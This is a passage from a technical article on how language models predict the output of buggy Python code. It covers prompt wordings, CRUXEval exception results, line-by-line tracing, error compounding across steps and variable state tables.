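which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. The exact calculation, from the coin tosses themselves, gives 0.016 for a split at least this uneven. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 46 out of 200 with 32 out of 200 would give about 0.08, and many researchers would conclude that the prompt had no clear effect.

The standard advice is to use the exact version when *b* + *c* is below about 25. Small experiments can easily produce fewer than six disagreements, in which case the exact test can't reach the customary 0.05 level however they split. Sixty programs in the same proportions would give about nine disagreements, split 7 to 2, and a p-value of 0.18. The test is worth running separately on intended and literal answers because, as the arithmetic prompt shows, one can change without the other. Cochran's Q test extends the method to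 three or more prompts.

### When no intended answers turn up

A good method may produce no intended answers in a test even if its true rate is above zero. Surgeons face the same problem when estimating the risk of an operation that has not yet caused complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) urged them to use a rule it credits to the statistician Hanley: if none of *n* patients has had a complication, we can be 95% confident that the true risk is at most 3/*n*.

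If the true rate of intended answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of almost exactly 3/*n* unless *n* is small. With no intended answers in 60 trials, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 trials with no intended answers.

The 5% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and they recommend combining the data with what is already known. Sixty clean trials are therefore less reassuring for a model whose close relatives often gave intended answers than for one whose relatives rarely did.

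The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty trials might consist of ten inputs to each of six programs, and a model that reads a loop correctly for one input will probably read it correctly for the other nine. In the worst case, the sixty trials provide only as much evidence as six independent ones, which would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 40%.

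## Telling the model not to fix the code

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking what the code does, not what its author meant it to do. Researchers have used such sentences since at least 2024, but have mostly not tested the same prompts without them.

### What each wording asks for

A new bug in the running example shows how the wordings differ. The loop now starts in the right place and runs one step too far:

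```python
def total(xs):
    """return the sum of all items"""
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(xs) + 1):
        s = s + xs[i]
    return s
```

On [4, 7, 2, 5], `i` takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the fourth pass, `s` is 18, the sum of the whole list. On the fifth pass, Python tries to read `xs[4]`, which doesn't exist, so it raises an `IndexError` and the function never returns a value. The literal answer is the error and the intended answer is 18. Even a model that follows the code correctly reaches 18 one step before the error.

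"Execute the code exactly as written" defines the task but doesn't specify what to answer when the code returns nothing. A model inclined to output a number may answer 18.

The instruction "Do not correct errors" can only stop a model from fixing errors it has detected. If a model misreads `range(len(xs) + 1)` as the far more common `range(len(xs))`, it corrects the error by accident, despite the instruction.

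"The code may contain bugs" is a statement about the code that gives the model a reason to distrust the name `total` and look closely at the loop, whether or not the loop is correct.

The instruction "If the code raises an exception, report it" presents an exception as a possible answer, which the model might not otherwise consider. An exception is an error, such as this `IndexError`, that stops a program unless the code handles it. No other wording in the list describes what a right answer for this function could look like.

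A solved example, such as the counterfeit experiment's `add_one` function that adds 2, shows that a strange-looking answer can be right. The words "as written" might not make that clear to a model.

### The clause in CRUXEval's prompt

Most published prompts combine several of these. In their direct-answer prompt for CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the code "may contain errors" and asked for its output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". Because this prompt tells models not to repair the code, scores under it can't serve as a baseline for what models do without that instruction.

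The chain-of-thought prompts for the same benchmark leave the clause out, and the one for the GPT models begins "What should the output of this code be", which could even encourage the model to give the intended answer. GPT-4's higher score with chain of thought therefore came without the clause. But the clause probably made little difference to either score, because these functions have no clear intended answer for a model to give instead of the actual output.

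Only some later papers kept the wording. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) used it for altered versions of the CRUXEval programs, and *Playing Psychic* (2026) used it for chains of two or three functions that feed into one another. Lam and colleagues asked only for "the exact output value", so they measured the losses from misleading comments without warning the models that the code might be wrong. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) asked for "the execution output" and, after a wrong answer, told the model to try again, up to five times. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore come partly from the prompts.

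### Does the clause reduce intended answers?

Telling the model not to fix the code is the most common remedy, but its effect is unknown. No published experiment seems to have added or removed only this instruction and counted how often the model gives the output the code was meant to produce instead of the output it does produce.

The closest evidence is the counterfeit experiment by Gu and colleagues. Every model received the clause and was also asked for the output of the code "as provided", but all except GPT-4 still frequently gave the intended answer. The instruction was therefore not enough for most models of that generation. It may still have reduced how often they made this error, but the experiment had no prompt without the clause for comparison.

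GPT-4 gave fewer intended answers than the open models, even though it wasn't shown the `add_one` example, which went only to models that answered directly. Its prompt instead had a worked solution for a function called `performOperation`, a name that suggests no particular result. The `add_one` example therefore can't explain GPT-4's advantage, but writing out its steps or being a stronger model might.

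Lam and colleagues did test one instruction by itself, the request to ignore comments, but they measured only its effect on accuracy.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, since it only requires testing a model on discriminating inputs with two prompts that differ only in the clause telling it not to fix the code. Current models probably follow such instructions better than those of 2023, but that is a guess without measurements.

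### How three 2025 models coped with altered programs

The best recent evidence on the wording of instructions comes from Spiess and colleagues, although they measured accuracy rather than intended answers. They tested fourteen models on CRUXEval: eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro. They changed the inputs and the programs before changing the prompt, and the results of those earlier changes affect how to interpret the prompt results.

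They made ten new inputs for each function by changing the original values without changing their types. They then restructured the programs in four ways that preserve the output: swapping the two sides of an operation, swapping blocks of code, converting between `for` and `while` loops, and inserting irrelevant code. In a separate test, they replaced every name with one drawn from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names were familiar but unrelated to the program.

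| Correct answers (%) | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |

The middle column is a measure that Spiess and colleagues introduced, program-level strict robustness. Each prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is the product of its ten predictions, so one mistake makes it 0, and the measure is the average over all programs:

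PSR = (1/|P|) × Σₚ Πᵢ [prediction for program p on input i is right]

If GPT-5.2's errors had fallen at random, it would have been right on all ten inputs for only about 10% of programs, since 0.796¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. It was right on all ten for 56%, so its errors are concentrated in certain programs that it can't follow.

The open models scored between 12% and 67% on the original inputs, and most lost less than three points on the new ones. Across all fourteen models, accuracy was lower on runs with more decisions (loop steps and conditions the program had to evaluate). It averaged 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with more than 27. The overall relationship was weak, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy tended to rise with the number of decisions.

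Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, did better than GPT-5.2 on everything except the original questions. Spiess and colleagues hypothesize that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression may have made it less prone to overfitting. The settings may also explain the result. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default API configuration, as many developers do, and defaults can differ in how much a model reasons before it answers.

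### Asking for exceptions

Spiess and colleagues collected 834 inputs that make the functions crash. Of these, 358 raise a `TypeError`, the error Python gives when an operation is given a value of the wrong type. They counted an answer as strictly correct if it contained the right exception type, its message, or a keyword such as "infinite" for a loop that never ends.

Under CRUXEval's prompt, GPT-5.2 rarely predicted an exception, but whenever it did, it named the right one. When it missed an exception, it usually predicted an ordinary value. It correctly predicted 83% of the `KeyError`s, which occur when a program looks up a missing dictionary entry, but only 25% of the `IndexError`s and 5% of the `TypeError`s.

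The prompt may explain much of this. It requires a "literal", a plain value such as 18 or "abc", and forbids extra information. An exception isn't a literal, so a model that followed the prompt exactly could not report one. Spiess and colleagues similarly suggest that models trained to follow instructions may follow them too narrowly.

They tested two changes, first separately and then together. In one, they told the model that if the code raises an exception, it should answer with the exception's type and message, and they included an example in which a function looks up position 4 in a list of three items. In the other, they told the model to analyse the types as well as the values of all variables.

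| Strictly correct on crashing inputs (%) | CRUXEval's prompt | With exceptions | With types | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8 | 80.6 | 15.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6 | 98.2 | 81.9 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 89.9 |

A gain of 66 points from a sentence and an example is far larger than a better model or a longer chain of thought usually brings. GPT-5.2 must already have been able to work out most of these crashes, since neither the sentence nor the example could have taught it how Python handles types. Telling it to pay attention to types hardly helped when the prompt didn't mention exceptions. But for Gemini 3 Pro, the type instruction alone recovered most of the loss, so some of its earlier errors probably came from overlooking the crash.

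Asking a model to name the exception doesn't help if it can't follow the program. Prenner and Robbes (2025) built *ThrowBench* from 2,466 programs in four languages, taken from their collection of contest submissions. About nine in ten crash, and the prompt listed the possible exceptions along with the option "no_exception". One Python program turns its input into a list of letters and later calls `islower()`, a string method, on the list. Its author evidently expected the check to work, but it raises an `AttributeError`. Six open models had F1 scores between 19% and 38%, a measure that reflects both missed exceptions and false alarms. The models are now old, and their 7 to 34 billion parameters were few even at the time.

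### The price on programs that run normally

An instruction that makes a model look for crashes may also make it predict crashes that don't happen. Spiess and colleagues tested this by giving the three models the prompt with both additions on the inputs that run without errors. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy stayed at 99.3%, and GPT-5 Nano's rose slightly, from 96.6% to 96.9%. GPT-5.2's fell from 81.4% to 76.0%, and the share of programs where it got every input right fell from 56% to 50%. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, it predicted an exception that doesn't occur. Spiess and colleagues couldn't explain the other new errors.

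With the new prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 23 points on the original benchmark inputs, from 99.1% to 76.2%, but by less than 4 points on the new inputs. It scored 99% only when the program, input and prompt were all the published ones, and changing any of them lowered its score to between 76% and 80%. GPT-5.2 may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, though a difference in settings between runs could also produce this pattern. In either case, the drop of less than 4 points is the better estimate of how much the new prompt lowers accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

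Whether the prompt is worth that loss depends on how often the code crashes. On the crashing inputs, the same prompt raised GPT-5.2's score by about 66 points. Given those two figures, the prompt produces more right answers overall when more than about one input in twenty causes a crash. The crash rate is well above that when someone is debugging a failing program, but may be below it when they are checking the outputs of working code.

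Warning a model about bugs carries a similar risk. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models asked to explain and fix code tended to assume that correct code had defects. They did this less when the prompt no longer required a fix and separated reading the requirements from checking the code. The models were judging code against a description, not predicting its output, so the result is a reason for caution about writing "the code may contain bugs" but doesn't measure how much that warning harms output prediction.

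### What else changed in the prompt

The exception results show that the prompt as a whole made a large difference, but not which part was responsible, because Spiess and colleagues added the instruction and the example together. Either might have been enough on its own, and testing them separately would settle this.

They describe the change as an addition to CRUXEval's prompt, but the combined version they print differs in two further ways. It lacks the words "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", and the crashing example replaces an ordinary one about adding a letter to a string. If the models received the prompt as printed, the gain came without that clause, so the clause isn't necessary for reporting crashes. GPT-5.2's losses on normal inputs could then come from the new instructions, the missing clause, or having one of its two examples end in an error. They tested only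 the combined prompt on normal inputs, so the effect of the exception wording alone on those inputs is unknown.

When a model predicts an ordinary value for an input that crashes one of CRUXEval's functions, it may be giving the result the function was meant to return, or it may have made a mistake. The version of `total` above could distinguish the two, because a model that ignores the crash and follows the function's name will answer 18.

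### An instruction to use

The following wording draws on these results. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

> Work out the result of running the Python code below, exactly as written, on the given input. Names and comments may be wrong. If they disagree with the statements, follow the statements. Do not correct or complete the code. Answer with the value it returns, the type of exception it raises, or "does not finish" if it runs forever.

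Three solved examples go with it:

| Code | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `def double(n): return n * 2` | 6 | 12 |
| `def add_one(n): return n + 2` | 17 | 19 |
| `def last(xs): return xs[len(xs)]` | [3, 8] | IndexError |

- **"Exactly as written"** settles which of the two possible questions the model should answer. Without it, a model could reasonably take a request about `total` as a request for the sum.
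- **"May or may not describe the code correctly"** points to the likely source of intended answers and avoids announcing a bug. The same sentence can accompany correct programs without misleading the model. Deleting the comments is still more reliable than warning about them.
- **"Do not correct or complete the code"** is for the model that notices the mistake and repairs it out of helpfulness. It also applies when the model has to pass the code to an interpreter, where it could make unrequested edits.
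- **"It may return a value, raise an exception or run forever"** has the best evidence behind it. The normal case comes first as a precaution against false alarms, though no one has tested whether the order matters. Endless loops need a mention of their own because Python raises no exception for them, and under CRUXEval's prompt GPT-5.2 recognised none of the 36 cases.
- **The answer format** gives each outcome a permitted form, which CRUXEval's request for a literal did not. It also makes the answers easy to score. Anyone who wants written steps should ask for them before the final answer, in a format of their own.
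- **The examples** cover a name that fits the code, a name that doesn't, and a crash. With only the last two, the model might conclude that every program in the set has something wrong with it.

The instruction doesn't include a request to find or fix the bug. That request should go in a later message, after the model has given the code's output, because asking for a repair can make a model report defects in code that has none.

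## Asking for a line-by-line trace

An instruction tells a model which answer to give and leaves the working to the model. A request for a trace prescribes the working too: the model has to write out the run one line at a time, with the values of the variables, before it states the output. Here is a trace of the original `total(xs)`, whose loop starts at 1, on [4, 7, 2, 5]:

```text
s = 0                  s is 0
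range(1, 4)            i will be 1, 2, 3
i = 1    s = 0 + 7     s is 7
i = 2    s = 7 + 2     s is 9
i = 3    s = 9 + 5     s is 14
return s               14
```

Each step the model writes becomes input for the next, so when it writes the last value of `s`, the text just before that value contains 9 + 5. The name `total` is still in the prompt and still biases the model towards 18, but the model now has only an easy addition to do. A model that answers immediately has to work out the result of the whole function at once.

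The model can only end at 18 by starting `i` at 0, which contradicts the code, or by returning 18 just after writing that `s` is 14, which contradicts its own text. The second contradiction is much more obvious, so most errors will probably occur at the `range` line. In the counterfeit experiment, GPT-4's steps for the bracket checker also went wrong at the faulty line.

### Models trained to trace

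Nye and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, before chat models existed. They used a 137-billion-parameter Google model that could write at most 512 tokens, so they left out test programs with longer traces.

The first experiments used artificial programs made of small whole numbers, `while` loops and `if` statements. The model was either given three solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuned, which means trained further on examples of the task. Later experiments used short human-written Python programs, each with three inputs, and a program counted as solved only if the model got all three outputs right.

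| Solved programs (%) | Direct answer | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| artificial, three examples in the prompt | 11 | 26.5 |
| artificial, fine-tuned | 20 | 41.5 |
| human-written, fine-tuned on 374 tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| the same, plus 17,000 programs the model wrote | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| the same, plus contest programs and single lines | not tested | 26.6 |

The 26.5% depends on lenient scoring. The model repeatedly labeled the final value `v0` instead of the required `output`, so it would have scored about zero under the strict rule.

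On the human-written programs, tracing at first did worse than direct answers by this measure, though it was slightly ahead when each input was counted separately (24.6% against 22.0%). More training data then improved tracing and made direct answers worse. To get the 17,000 extra programs, Nye and colleagues had the model attempt each training task 80 times and ran the attempts. They kept even wrong attempts if these ran without an error, and recorded what they actually returned, so the model learned from the real output of faulty code. The contest programs also included wrong submissions, and where one crashed, the trace ended with the error message.

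The test programs, however, were all correct solutions, so these results can't show whether tracing makes intended answers rarer.

A side experiment on adding long numbers supports the idea that the model has to write out the steps when it answers. The researchers took a model that had learned to write out its steps and trained it further to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen the steps. But a correct answer doesn't always come from a correct trace. With only the 374 tasks for training, the model got 24.6% of the outputs right but only 6.7% of the traces. This gap matters for judging whether a written trace is a real execution.

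### The Chain of Simulation prompt

Later models can write a trace without special training. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, proposed a prompt for this called Chain of Simulation. It shows the code and then gives three numbered instructions:

1. Simulate the program "instruction by instruction".
2. Report the trace at the end of each iteration, meaning each pass through a loop.
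3. Think step by step and give the function's output for a particular input.

The researchers compared the line-by-line trace prompt with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Both prompts ask for steps, so the comparison measures what asking for a trace adds. They tested GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta. The trace prompt did better than chain-of-thought on one model and worse on the other.

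On straight-line programs, which are lists of assignments, additions and subtractions without loops, the prompt helped GPT-4 and left LLaMA3-70B unchanged or slightly worse. On nested loops it helped LLaMA3-70B a little and made GPT-4 worse. A program of the second kind looks like this:

```python
def f(n):
    a = -2
    for _ in range(n):
        for _ in range(n):
            for _ in range(n):
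                a += 2
    return a
```

For `n` = 5 the innermost line runs 125 times, so the result is −2 + 250 = 248. With nine levels of loops, the most in the experiment, it would run almost two million times, which is too many to trace. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote much less than LLaMA3-70B on deeply nested programs but still often got the right result, which they attribute to pattern matching. Prompting the model to trace every pass takes away a shortcut that often works. Multiplying out the passes is also a different shortcut from answering 18 for `total`, because it is based on the statements rather than the name.

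On the straight-line programs, most errors came in replies that gave a result without a trace (more than 95% for GPT-4, according to the paper). This fits the mechanism, but the models left out the trace on their own, and they may have done so more often on harder programs.

Some written traces failed as well. In one program, GPT-4 had to find the final value of `a4`. Reduced to the lines that matter, it reads:

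```python
a1 = 1; a3 = 10
a3 += a3
a4 = a3
a1 -= a3
a3 += a1
a3 += a1
```

GPT-4's steps looked like a trace, but it worked through the program one variable at a time instead of in order of execution. When the third line runs, `a3` is 20, so `a4` becomes 20 and doesn't change afterwards. GPT-4 followed `a3` through the later lines, arrived at 22 and gave that as the value of `a4`. It also used 1 for `a1` in those later lines, although the line before them had lowered `a1` to −19.

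Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help. La Malfa and colleagues tried one to three programs with their traces, and also an explanation of each type of instruction. For LLaMA3-70B the examples lowered accuracy, especially on long programs, because they used up space the model needed for its own trace. In 2021 models needed examples to show them what a trace was, but newer models can write one without them. In the example printed in the paper, the program never gives `a4` a starting value, so Python would stop with a `NameError`, yet the trace uses 4 and continues. This may only be a misprint, but a model that imitated the trace would learn to fill in missing values without reporting the error.

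### Familiar algorithms with a change

The part of this work closest to intended answers pairs five well-known algorithms with altered versions of about the same length and complexity:

| Known algorithm | Altered version |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers (10 gives 55) | Padovan numbers (10 gives 12) |
| bubble sort, smallest first | bubble sort, largest first |
| sum of the numbers below *n* (10 gives 45) | the same, adding even numbers and subtracting odd ones (10 gives −5) |
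| test whether *n* is prime | test whether *n* + 1 is prime |
| sum of the numbers in a Collatz sequence | sum of only the even ones |

Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and each Padovan number is the sum of the numbers two and three places before it. A Collatz sequence halves each even number, and triples each odd one and adds 1. The researchers used the most common GitHub versions of the known algorithms and removed the function names, so only the structure of the code could suggest the familiar result. They ran 50 simulations of each function on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B.

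All three models were accurate on the known algorithms and much less accurate on the altered ones. The Chain of Simulation prompt "marginally improved" accuracy on the altered versions. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the prompt reduces memorisation. The paper shows the accuracies only as bars in a chart. An extended version, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), reports the same experiment and again calls the improvement marginal.

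This is weaker evidence about intended answers than it seems. A model that answers 55 for the tenth Padovan number has almost certainly followed the familiar Fibonacci form, while one that answers 13 has probably made a slip, but the experiment counts both as wrong. The prime test has the same weakness as the bracket checker, since it allows only True or False. Part of the drop may also come from unusually high scores on the known algorithms, because a model can remember that the tenth Fibonacci number is 55 without simulating anything.

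A smaller experiment shows the influence of the familiar form more clearly. When GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct had to continue the code of the Padovan function, its third most likely continuation came from the Fibonacci function. However, this experiment involved writing code, not predicting its output.

The paper also contains what may be an accidental test of intended answers. Among the failures of their prompt, La Malfa and colleagues list a bubble sort that is meant to put the largest item first and uses these two lines to swap neighbours:

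```python
v[j] = max(v[j], v[j+1])
v[j+1] = min(v[j], v[j+1])
```

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 never got it right, which the paper attributes to the more convoluted swap. But the code as printed doesn't sort. If `v` begins with 1 and 2, the first line changes the 1 to 2, and the second line then takes the smaller of 2 and 2, so the 1 is lost. On [1, 2, 3] the function returns [3, 3, 3], not [3, 2, 1]. If the researchers got the correct answers by running this code, as they generally did, a model that returned a properly sorted list every time would have scored zero. This may explain the result, but it is a guess, because the paper doesn't print the models' answers. The example would be worth repeating with a line-by-line trace, which would show the 1 disappearing after two lines.

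### Lazy execution

A model can also stop simulating partway through, or never start, even when the prompt asks for steps. La Malfa and colleagues gave models eight sorting algorithms, each in two versions, one using loops and one using recursion (a function that calls itself), along with lists of 10, 20, 30 or 40 numbers.

GPT-3.5-Turbo often gave the right result for common algorithms such as insertion sort. For less common ones, it wrote out the steps and failed even on short lists. On lists of 40 numbers, where simulation is hardest, it became accurate and its replies got much shorter, because it had stopped simulating the algorithm and was just writing the sorted list. The researchers call this the "lazy execution regime".

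An ordinary bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers 45 times to sort a list of 10 and 780 times to sort a list of 40. Writing out the 40-number list after each comparison would take about 31,000 numbers, more than GPT-3.5-Turbo could fit into a reply.

All eight algorithms sort correctly, so the model could answer correctly without following the code, and its score went up. If a sort were faulty, the same behaviour would give the correctly sorted list instead of the code's actual output. A long input would make this behaviour more likely.

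A model that skips the simulation sometimes makes errors that running the code could not produce. In one bubble sort, the input list of 30 numbers contained 58 four times, but the model returned 29 numbers, with 58 only three times. Bubble sort only swaps neighbours, so it can't lose an item. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that a fourth 58 in a row was too improbable as text, which is the same bias that made GPT-4 count 29 letters as 30.

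It isn't clear how widespread lazy execution was, even among models of that time. The main text of the 2025 version reports the same trends in GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B, but a caption in its appendix says that GPT-4 did not show lazy execution.

### How small errors add up

A complete trace avoids shortcuts, but its extra steps give the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, the chance that all *t* steps are right is *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%.

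Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 |

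Cutting a model's error rate to a tenth lets it produce a correct trace about ten times as long, so a small difference between two models on short programs can become a large one on long programs.

Tracing `total([4, 7, 2, 5])` takes about nine steps, so accumulated errors hardly matter. Even with 99% accuracy per step, the whole trace is right 91% of the time. Misreading `range` is a bigger danger. The bubble sort on 40 numbers takes 780 comparisons, and a model would get them all right 46% of the time with 99.9% accuracy per comparison, but almost never with 99%.

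Such slips mostly produce wrong answers other than the intended one. On a long run, a trace could therefore lower both the intended-answer rate and accuracy, because it replaces a confident guess with a long calculation that goes wrong somewhere. That might still help someone looking for a bug, since they are more likely to check an answer that looks strange.

### Whether the steps are independent

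Sinha and colleagues used the formula only as an illustration and then tested its assumptions. Their task resembles a simple loop. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt contains the plan and all the necessary facts, so failures come from errors in carrying out the steps.

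Nearly all the models tested, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, were almost perfect on the first word. Yet when answering without intermediate steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would give the same result, but its first answers were far more accurate than that. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

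To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers. Even when all the replacements were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the drop. Wrong totals lowered accuracy further, and the more there were, the further it fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. They judged each turn only by whether the model added the new number correctly to its own previous total, so this effect is separate from errors carrying over into the next line. Very large models handled a long correct history well, but still lost accuracy when the history contained errors.

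The formula is therefore too optimistic for such models. One slip in a trace makes another slip more likely.

Differences between programs have the opposite effect, raising the overall success rate. Suppose a model simulates half of all programs perfectly and gets 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but over 100 steps it succeeds on 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 13% ≈ 57% of programs, not the 37% given by 0.99^100. GPT-5.2's errors on new CRUXEval inputs were similarly concentrated in certain programs. Raising the average step accuracy to the power of the number of steps therefore doesn't reliably predict success on a particular program.

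Models trained to reason did better on both counts. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may make a model less likely to continue in the style of earlier text, or that the model may start afresh each turn because the conversation no longer contains its earlier reasoning. The second explanation wouldn't apply within a single trace, where the earlier steps are still present.

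They then gave each model many words at once and looked for the largest number it could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about one in 540. All four models date from 2025. Without written steps, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. The steps also have to build on one another. When the researchers took the most common of many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens as a chain of thought, it improved only slightly.

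Adding numbers from a list is simpler than most code because it has no branches, no changing types and no function name that suggests a different total. The figures give an upper range for how long a trace can be, but they don't measure how literally these models read programs.

### Does a tracing prompt still help reasoning models?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether explicitly asking reasoning models of 2025 or 2026 for a trace changes their accuracy or how often they give intended answers. These models already write intermediate steps, so the request can only change what kind of steps they write.

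The closest evidence comes from a test of a different instruction, in which Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total in every turn and add everything up again if necessary. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved. They overthought the check and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in it. Gemma 3 models with chain-of-thought prompting improved at first, but then collapsed earlier than without the checks, because the checks filled the context window. Asking for more work therefore doesn't guarantee better results, though this finding may not apply to line-by-line traces, since a trace isn't a check.

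Several groups have meanwhile trained models to trace code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded real runs of about 30 million Python functions and had another model turn the records into step-by-step explanations. Training on these explanations raised CRUXEval output prediction from 37.5% to 68.0% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and from 48.5% to 75.5% for one with 7 billion. Both models then underwent reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correctly predicted output. After that, the explanations added between 4 and 14 points on contest programs, and the smaller model gained more. Stronger models that have learned to reason about code may therefore gain less from explicit traces, though the comparisons before and after reinforcement learning use different tests.

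Maimon and colleagues preferred explanations in ordinary prose to a rigid format, partly because prose can mention the purpose of an operation and summarise a long loop, such as one that reverses a string letter by letter. This saves space when the code works, but if a bug makes the loop miss the first letter, "reverses the string" describes the intended result instead of the actual one. The researchers discarded explanations with wrong outputs, so the training data didn't contain that error, but a model could still pick up the habit of summarising code by its purpose. The reinforcement learning also used only correct solutions, so a model that recognised the problem and solved it in its own way would have earned the same reward as one that followed the code. The contest programs in the test did include wrong solutions, but the reported accuracies combine them with the correct ones, so they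 don't show how well the model executed the wrong ones.

*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) keeps the model closer to the code by having it predict intermediate values. Another model first inserts `print` statements into the program, and the trained model must then predict each printed value, reasoning before each one, until it reaches the final output. A person can use the same idea without training a model by adding `print(i, s)` inside the loop of `total` and asking what the program prints. The literal answer is then `1 7`, `2 9`, `3 14` and the returned `14`, so a model must now state where `i` starts to answer correctly.

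A tracing prompt probably improves accuracy only slightly for current reasoning models on short programs. But GPT-5.2 scores much lower on new inputs, which leaves room for improvement, and nobody seems to have tried the prompt there. Evidence is most lacking for intended answers, where a model's own chain of thought can start from the function's purpose.

### Wording the request

The failures above suggest a more specific request than "think step by step". This version is untested, like the instruction it would follow:

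> Before you answer, write out the run line by line, in the order Python executes the lines. Before each loop, write the values the loop variable will take. After each line, write the new value of every variable it changes. Do not skip or summarise any pass. Copy your answer from the end of the trace.

Asking for the order of execution is meant to prevent traces like GPT-4's for `a4`. The loop values come first because errors in `total` start there, and a model that has written "1, 2, 3" has set the values before it begins adding. The ban on summaries is meant to prevent lazy execution, and the last sentence is meant to prevent a final answer that isn't based on the trace.

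Very long traces are still impractical. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used written-out traces as training data, and those for graph algorithms often exceeded tens of thousands of tokens as the inputs grew. A table of variable values saves some of that space, but a smaller input often saves more. For example, `total([4, 7])` returns 7 instead of the intended 11, so it shows the difference between the code's actual and intended behavior as well as a list of 40 numbers would, and its loop runs only once.

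## Keeping a table of variable values

A state table is a trace in fixed columns, with one row per step and one column per variable. Here is `total(xs)` again with its lines numbered, followed by the table for [4, 7, 2, 5]:

```text
1  def total(xs):
2      """return the sum of all items"""
3      s = 0
4      for i in range(1, len(xs)):
5          s = s + xs[i]
6      return s
```

| Step | Line | i | xs[i] | s | Loop condition |
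|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 < 4: yes |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 < 4: yes |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | – |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 < 4: yes |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 14 | – |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 4 < 4: no |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 | – |

The bug is visible at step 2, the first row of the loop. `i` is 1 instead of 0, so `xs[i]` is 7, although the list begins with 4. The 4 never appears in the `xs[i]` column.

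In a free-form trace, the model chooses what to write about each step, so it can leave out the value of `i` or describe a pass through the loop as "add the next item". In a table, a missing value shows up as an empty cell. A model that misreads the `range` line can still fill in a tidy table that ends at 18, but a reader can find the mistake by checking the first value of `i`.

### Designing the table

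The length of the table depends most on whether each row restates every variable or only the ones that changed. With 10 variables and 200 steps, a full table has 2,000 values, while a record of changes has about 200 if one value changes per step. The saving is less than tenfold once every row also has a step number and a line number, because the totals become 2,400 and about 600, and the record of changes must also name the variable that changed. If the record is laid out as a table, the model also has to write a separator for each empty cell. A plain list, with entries such as "step 5, line 5: s = 9", is therefore shorter.

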